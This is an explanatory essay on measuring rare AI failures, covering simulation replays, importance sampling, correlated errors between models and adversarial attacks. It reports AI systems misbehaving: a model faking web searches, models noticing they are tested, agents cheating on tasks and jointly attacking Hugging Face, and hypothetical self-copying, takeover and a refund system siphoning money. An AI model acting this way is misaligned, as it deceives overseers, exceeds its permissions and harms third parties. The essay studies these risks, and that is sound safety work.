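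The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The previous model had done this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that the simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before it first reached users in GPT-5.1, which is encouraging, although this is only one success and the behaviour was fairly common.

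Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change live systems, so letting an unreleased model repeat an old task could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model instead invented the tools' responses, with access to the original code and records of past responses. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

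### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and it can change how the model behaves. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
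| Its written reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Its written reasoning considers how overseers will judge it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% in alignment tests |

The simulation is much closer to real use than traditional tests by all three measures. The model often recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as exam questions or a request to produce a file with a particular name. The last two measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss cases where it recognised a test but didn't write this down.

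### The rarest failure that replaying can find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than one in 35,000 replies. The threshold comes from the sample of 700,000 conversations, in which a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. The team assumed that there were no more than ten, and that its automated audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour.

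A model that answers a billion messages a day could still produce more than 28,000 cases a day of a behaviour just below this threshold. The method soon becomes unreliable for rarer failures. If something happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 90% chance of missing it. OpenAI therefore describes the method as an addition to tests that deliberately provoke failures, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen.

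### Using the model's own probabilities

Language models have one advantage over aircraft for this purpose. A model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone with access to those probabilities can multiply them to find the chance of a whole reply. If a reply has 100 tokens and each had a 50% chance, the reply has a probability of

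(1/2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹.

A single calculation gives this reply's exact probability, even though nobody would ever see it by sampling. But a failure can usually be worded in countless ways and follow from countless inputs, so researchers have to work out the total probability without listing every case.

Models that seem safe can still give rare harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. It complied at least once with 74% of the requests when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

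### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Hydrologists use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to the queries people send to a model. Each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

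Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ,

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten worst queries in a test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Multiplying *n* by ten has halved the exponent from 8 to 4, so the formula halves it again with each further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should exceed 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻¹. A developer who tested 1,000 queries without seeing a single failure could therefore predict that, among 100,000 queries, the worst would produce the behaviour about one time in ten.

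The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They could check the predictions by calculating the elicitation probability of every query. To limit the computation, they mostly used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the instructions.

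The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, although 72% came within a factor of ten. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any reply that contained a key part of the instructions, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But they estimated the probabilities in that experiment from a few hundred replies per query, so they couldn't measure very small ones.

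The method assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the test contained. It also assumes that the pattern among the ten worst test queries continues far beyond them, which Jones and colleagues checked only for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. River records might help us predict a great flood caused by rain, but not one caused by a dam bursting. Similarly, if one query in a million triggers a different mechanism in the model, a test of 1,000 queries will probably show no sign of it.

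### Sampling from an altered model

Another approach is to make the failure common on purpose and then correct for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 times. Researchers who sample 500 replies have only about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful ones. If they alter the model to make each harmful reply 5,000 times as likely, half its replies will be harmful, and they will see about 250 in a sample of 500. They then count each as 1/5,000 of a failure, which gives 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or one in 10,000, the original model's true rate.

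This is importance sampling. In general, if *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of a reply *x* and *q*(*x*) is the altered model's, researchers draw *N* replies from the altered model and calculate

P(failure) ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't.

Angell and colleagues change a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They find the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model writes. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They compared their estimates with the failure rates in 10,000 ordinary replies per request. This comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. At a rate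 of 10⁻⁴, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 replies contain no failures, and they excluded requests where this happened.

They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. For Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, they estimated that probability at 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request for ways to demean people. Among 25 rewordings with the same meaning, the highest estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³. If people used all 26 versions equally often, the average would be at least 6 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten million times the estimate for the original. Nobody could check 5 × 10⁻¹² by sampling, but even a large error in it would hardly change the average. The failure rate for a single wording is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in use.

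Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model misses some kinds of failure. Suppose 99% of the original model's failures take one form, and the altered model produces only the other form. The estimate will be 100 times too low, and nothing in the samples will reveal the mistake. If the altered model does occasionally produce the common form, each instance gets an enormous weight, and the estimate jumps.

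Weights are less stable for long replies, because the weight of a reply is the product of the two models' probability ratios for every token. Suppose the two models' probabilities for each token differ by about 5%, up or down at random. Over 1,000 tokens, these differences typically multiply to a factor of about five. Over 100,000 tokens, as in a long agent task, the factor is typically several million.

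In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to control both problems by retraining the model to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They increase the penalty when the importance weights become unstable. They tested this on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, and compared the results with independent estimates of the true probabilities. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the method's estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the independent ones. Each estimate took only 128 samples once the altered model was ready. The largest model they tested has 2.6 billion parameters, because checking hundreds of rare events on a bigger one would have taken too much computing power.

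### Sampling from altered inputs

Failures can also be rare because the inputs that cause them are rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a model that always chooses its most likely next token, so the input is the only source of randomness. They asked how often random text would make the model choose a particular token. When that probability is as small as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, ordinary sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero. They instead searched for inputs that made the token more likely, sampled more of those, and reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling.

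*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to tests on which models now score almost perfectly. In a million queries, a score of 99.9% means 1,000 failures and a score of 99.999% means 10, though the two scores look alike. The method gradually identifies which kinds of question cause errors, samples more of those, and adjusts the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

In both cases, researchers have to specify how likely each input is. Wu and Hilton used random strings of tokens, whose probabilities are easy to specify, but nobody knows the probability of each situation an AI agent might meet over the next ten years.

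### Searching step by step

A very rare event may be easier to reach through a series of less rare ones. If *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₘ are increasingly severe events, and each can happen only if the one before it does, then

P(*F*ₘ) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × P(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁).

If an event requires six steps, and each has a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened, the event has a one-in-a-million chance overall. To estimate that chance, researchers need only enough samples at each step to measure a probability of one in ten.

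RARETRAP, a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, uses this to estimate how often a model writes extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computing power. It needs no access to a model's internal calculations, so it works on commercial models. In one test, Eshra and colleagues sent 1,000 random prompts to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 100 that produced the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. They made small changes to these prompts to get 900 more that also passed 878 tokens, or kept the old prompt when a change failed. The longest tenth of this new set passed 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set passed 8,118. In the fourth set, about 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is therefore

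0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 3,000, from 3,700 prompts in all. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with ordinary sampling in four settings. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the margin of error of ordinary sampling. They don't claim that RARETRAP is accurate for much rarer events. They also warn that the figures aren't estimates of how often users would see such replies, because the prompts are 40-token strings derived from random numbers. Using a different small model to generate the prompts could change an estimate by up to a factor of 100.

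Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply the step-by-step approach inside the model. They study Wu and Hilton's problem by searching for activations that bring the chosen token closer to being the model's first choice. The main risk is that the search finds activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu tested events with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ on models of one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the "true" probability at that level has a standard error of 48%.

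Parulekar and Liu also examine how to score such estimates. If the true probability is *q* and the estimate is *p*, one existing penalty is

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low, so the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is almost five times as large as for a tenfold overestimate. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's input searches often gave for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's version stays finite and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates.

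The choice of penalty changed which method performed best. With roughly equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, Parulekar and Liu's own method did best on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A regulator who worried mainly about missing a catastrophe might therefore reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

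Step-by-step methods are developing quickly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea while the model is writing a reply. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in the failure, without needing an altered model.

### How far the checked estimates reach

| Work | Failure | Rarest rate checked | Source of the true rate |
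|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 | About 1 in 45,000 replies | Real use after release |
| Jones and colleagues | Harmful instructions | The worst of 90,000 queries | Calculation for every query |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful replies | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 replies per request |
| Eshra and colleagues | Very long or repetitive replies | No lower than about 10⁻⁴ | Ordinary sampling |
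| Parulekar and Liu | A chosen next token | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Yang and colleagues | Events such as a chosen token appearing | 10⁻⁹ | Independent estimates |

The lowest figures are as small as the airliner budget of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but the budgets given earlier for a global catastrophe were 10⁻²⁰ per action, or 10⁻¹⁴ if only one action in a million is dangerous. Even 10⁻¹⁴ is 100,000 times smaller than any figure researchers have checked, and they checked those figures on models far simpler than any that might cause a catastrophe.

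These methods can in principle produce an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴, but it would be hard to check. To see four examples of such an event, as in Parulekar and Liu's benchmark, researchers would need about 400 trillion trials. They could instead test a method on events whose probability they can calculate exactly, such as a model producing one fixed sentence. That would show that the method handles tiny probabilities correctly, but not that it finds all the different ways a real failure could happen.

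### From a bad reply to a catastrophe

Researchers chose these failures because they can be detected automatically. A program can easily check whether a reply contains a certain word or runs to 20,000 tokens, and another model can judge, with some mistakes, whether a reply is harmful. None of these events is a catastrophe by itself. Instructions for a weapon do harm only if someone receives them, can follow them and isn't stopped. An AI system that tried to take control from people would also have to succeed, probably over many steps and against resistance.

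Suppose researchers could show that a model attempts something of this kind in only one action in a billion. With 10¹² consequential actions a year, there would still be 1,000 attempts. To keep the yearly chance of catastrophe within a limit of 10⁻⁸, each attempt would need to have a chance below 10⁻¹¹ of causing one. That chance depends on computer security, how people respond and what other AI systems do, so nobody can calculate it from the model's own probabilities.

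An estimate of how often a model tries to copy itself to outside computers would still be useful, as a limit on leaks is for Mars samples. If developers could define such an attempt and simulate the circumstances realistically, they could try to estimate its rate in the same way as other rare events. That would give them a measured rate for the first step toward a catastrophe, but not for the catastrophe itself.

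Takeover attempts would be difficult even to find with current methods, because most of these methods need a measure of how close an output is to the rare event. Length works as a measure when searching for 20,000-token replies, but there is no obvious measure of how close a model is to taking over. A poor measure can mislead. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a standard readability formula to search for very hard-to-read text from a tiny model that writes children's stories. Many of the most extreme results were long repetitions that the formula scored as difficult prose, including one in which the syllable "ru" appears more than 50 times.

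Very long replies have a similar weakness as a proxy for catastrophe. They often occur when a model is given a meaningless prompt and fails to end its reply, whereas a takeover would require it to act competently for a long time. A developer could therefore halve the rate of runaway replies without making a takeover less likely.

Altering the model requires a target too. Angell and colleagues could use examples of harmful text, but nobody has an example of an AI system permanently ending human control. Researchers could write fictional examples and train a model towards them. Its samples would mostly show the routes to that outcome they had thought of, and the estimate would probably be too low if the most likely route was one they had missed.

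Researchers found the errors in all these methods by comparing estimates with events that had happened or that they could safely produce. OpenAI counted the cases of calculator hacking in real use and found that its forecast was 21 times too low. It could then look for the cause and improve the simulation. Nobody could correct a forecast for irreversible global harm in this way.

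## What if failures are correlated?

Engineers often reach tiny failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones, as in the fault tree for cockpit displays. Take a reactor with two emergency shutdown channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a common cause that disables both, such as a technician setting both incorrectly. The probability becomes

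0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶,

which is 500 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A third channel wouldn't help if the same mistake disabled that one too. To get the shared part down to 10⁻⁸, engineers would have to show that no more than one failure in 10,000 has a common cause.

### Programs written separately

Engineers can give hardware channels separate power supplies and put them in separate rooms. The equivalent for software is N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and the system uses the majority result when their outputs differ. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

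Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss it with each other. After each program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they trusted.

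Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed at once on two of those.

Students who had never met made similar mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail on 37 inputs, and another program with the same mistake failed on all of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone.

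Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and the leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment along with several former students. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming too casual, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics also cited a later UCLA study that found few identical faults, but programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and the study's published papers reported no test of independence.

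A NASA-led study of 20 programs provided better evidence, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended. The researchers, who included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about 17 times less often than single programs. With independent failures, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

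### Why tests can't establish independence

Butler and Finelli, the NASA engineers who calculated the million-year test, considered whether voting could avoid the need for so much testing. With three programs, the system fails when at least two fail on the same input. If each fails with probability *p* and they are independent, the system's failure probability is about 3*p*². For programs that run once a second and fail once in a million runs, that gives

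3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸ per hour.

But if failures aren't independent, the same three programs could have a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Engineers then can't calculate the probability that a pair fails together by multiplying the individual rates. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to show that each pair fails together less often than that, which would take as much testing as before.

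Even a long test can be misleading. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷, a test lasting 100 years still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers might conclude that the programs are independent and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000. Experiments can disprove independence when joint failures are fairly common, as in Knight and Leveson's data, but they can't confirm it at the low failure rates that dangerous systems require.

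### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so an input that exposes a flaw in one copy can expose it in all of them. Different companies' models have different weights, but the companies use similar methods and much of the same training data.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs checked the circle that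 passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and voting helped partly because two better programs could overrule it. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each of those inputs.

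In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five solutions, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which is worrying because rare failures often involve unusual inputs.

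Models make the same mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be the same across models.

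*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate of matching answers, 87%. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each was wrong about a third of the time, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would have predicted less than one. If *k* models have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

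*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

Forecasting errors may be even more similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast look wrong.

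### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose the failures of three models depend on two fair coin tosses. Model A fails if the first coin lands heads, model B fails if the second does, and model C fails if the coins match. Any two of these models fail independently, yet all three fail when both coins land heads, which happens a quarter of the time. If C instead fails when the coins differ, each pair is still independent, but all three never fail together.

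*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the effect with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and any mistakes in the answer key would also have looked like failures of every model.

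Choosing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

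*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgments. That share also depended on each model's accuracy, and a less similar partner could be less accurate.

Correlation matters far more when failures are rare. If each model fails once in 10,000 times, the first term is only 10⁻⁸. A correlation of 0.36 would make the total 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would still leave it at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 2,600 times the figure for independent failures. Nobody knows whether correlations measured on common mistakes apply to rare ones, and it would be hard to find out, for the reason Butler and Finelli give.

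### When separate agents communicate

Systems can also fail together because they influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents installed software through a shared repository that did not keep their activity separate. Some agents, mostly those given accidentally impossible tasks, noticed others there and began leaving messages.

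About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many were trying to cheat on impossible tasks by getting private data from Hugging Face that might reveal how the test was scored. One agent found a way to make the company's servers release unrelated data. After another agent reproduced the trick and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

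Testing agents one at a time could not have predicted this number. If such tests had shown that each agent had a 5% chance of joining an attack, and the agents had then acted independently, about 27 of the 533 would have joined, not 480 or more. Working together also made the agents more capable. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached the milestones the group did.

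Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, so the same or similar weights did not make every agent fail. The failure also required a common motive and a way to communicate. Buhl and colleagues' safety case depends on bad actions occurring independently, and this incident shows how an overlooked connection can undermine that assumption.

### A million copies

Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one fails each day. If they fail only together, almost every day passes without a failure, but all million copies fail at once about every 2,700 years on average. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by the failure rate per copy.

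Identical copies could fail separately or all at once, depending on what triggers the flaw. If only a very odd question triggers it, and users ask different questions, copies will fail at different times. If the trigger is a date or a news story that reaches every copy, they will all fail at once. There could also be a mixture. The middle row of this table is for the case where 5% of each copy's failures occur when the whole fleet fails.

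| How copies fail | Failures in a typical year | Average time until all fail at once | Chance per year that all fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 365 | Practically never | Practically zero |
| 5% of failures shared | About 347 | 55,000 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Only together | None | 2,700 years | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The middle case would be very hard to recognise. The company would see about one failure a day, fix each one, and have no sign that the copies could all fail together. If such a joint failure would cause irreversible global harm, the yearly risk would be about 1,800 times the looser end of Russell's range.

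A fleet whose copies fail only together would probably go a year without a failure. Because all the copies ran on the same 365 days, the company would have only 365 independent trials, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.8% per day. If the company counted each copy separately, it would have 365 million days of use and an upper limit of about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per copy per day, which is more than 100 times lower than the true rate.

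Whether correlation makes matters worse depends on how failures cause harm. If each failure costs a shop one wrong refund, correlation doesn't change the average cost. If a catastrophe requires at least 1,000 copies to fail on the same day, independent copies will practically never cause one, but copies that fail together will. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, independent copies are much worse, because their first failure will probably come within days, rather than after thousands of years as it would if the copies failed together.

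### What diversity can buy

Using different models can protect against faults specific to one model, as it did in Ron and colleagues' experiment. It works better if developers measure which models fail on different inputs, because the overlap between failures can differ. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, it varied widely between pairs of models. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for any single cause that could disable several parts and change the design to remove it, rather than relying on chance to make backups independent.

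Diversity can also reveal errors without correcting them. Two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed too much, because the aircraft could still land safely by other means. An AI system could similarly stop when two models disagree, if stopping is safe. But this doesn't help when both make the same mistake. If Kohli's panel had stopped at every disagreement, it would have stopped on 681 of the 1,000 items and still given a wrong answer on 29 of the other 319.

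Some shared mistakes can be detected even when models agree. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models label both claims true, they share an error that can be detected without knowing the right answer. The method misses cases where both models consistently get the comparison backwards.

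Diversity can also increase risk when one failure is enough for disaster. Suppose each of ten models has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten are flawed is 10⁻²⁰, although a cause shared by all ten would raise it to 1 in 2,000 even if it accounted for just 5% of each model's risk. If the sound models could contain the flawed ones, replacing a single model with these ten would make the world much safer. But the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6%, so if any flawed model could cause irreversible global harm by itself, using ten would be almost ten times as dangerous as using one.

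## What if failures are chosen and not random?

A system's failure rate depends on its operational profile, which is how often it receives each kind of input. Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to one in a billion of the requests ordinary users send. An attacker who finds such a request can send it a thousand times a day, and for that attacker the failure rate is close to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed.

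The search can be quick, because attackers don't try requests at random. In one of Angell and colleagues' tests, a rewording made a harmful reply about 300 million times as likely. Attackers can also share what they find, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

Aviation and nuclear regulators exclude sabotage from their numerical limits and handle it separately. That separation is harder to make with AI, because the system itself might choose when to fail.

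### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another program trained solely to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

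Go programs should have been hard to attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, points out that resisting an opponent is the whole purpose of a Go program. KataGo also searches possible continuations before each move, which should catch some of its neural network's mistakes. Longer searches made the attack harder, but it still worked when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps per move, far more than it needs to beat people. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

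The same attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned it and could beat the programs consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues then tested versions of KataGo given extra training against the attack and found that they still had the underlying weakness.

Suppose KataGo had won 3,000 games in a row against professional players. The rule of three would correctly put its chance of losing to such players below one in 1,000. But the same program loses 97% of the time against an opponent built to exploit it.

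The FAR.AI essay gives a 20% chance that researchers solve this problem before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that they never solve it. Solving it would mean that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These are personal estimates from 2023, but they come from a group that includes some of the people who beat KataGo.

The attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked, with no penalty for losing. A developer might be able to deny other attackers that advantage by running its model on its own computers, where it can limit attempts and watch for suspicious ones. It can't do either once people have downloaded a copy. Against human attackers, it therefore makes more sense to measure how much effort an attack takes than how often the model fails in ordinary use.

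### Benign and malign failures

Christiano separates failures by whether the system stays competent. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and does badly. Its behavior may be erratic, or it may help an outside attacker, as KataGo's blunders did. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. For example, if a shop's refund system misreads a foreign receipt and pays twice, the failure is benign. The failure is malign if the system works out that nobody reviews refunds under $50 and starts sending small ones to an account it controls.

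Benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can. But they don't consistently favour one outcome, and Christiano thinks eliminating them in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures consistently favour the system's goals over people's. He considers these less likely, and hopes developers can avoid them even in the worst case. One reason is that a model can act intelligently only by using abilities it developed in training. A malign failure would therefore have to use parts of the model that were already active during training, and developers might find those parts by inspecting the model.

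Tests of behaviour alone could miss the problem. Christiano imagines aliens who evolve humans in a simulation and train them to solve maths problems. The humans solve every problem they get, so the aliens conclude that they always will. But the humans might be solving them only because they expect to die otherwise, and might stop as soon as they saw a way to escape. The aliens couldn't discover this by setting more maths problems.

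Random and chosen failures can be hard to separate. A system might predict what people want and then search for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the error is accidental, but the system will competently pursue the wrong thing.

### Does training work against its developers?

A malign failure seems to call for worst-case thinking, in which developers assume that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that this approach is right for only part of the problem.

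If a company has already built a misaligned AI and ten clever people check the actions it proposes, the AI will probably find something harmful that they miss. Only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, but that doesn't protect anyone, because the AI is searching for one of them. Blocking some of these actions achieves little if others remain.

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its score and doesn't search for a misaligned AI. Whether the result is dangerous depends on which models score well. If half the models that training might produce are aligned, the company has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, not just on whether one is possible.

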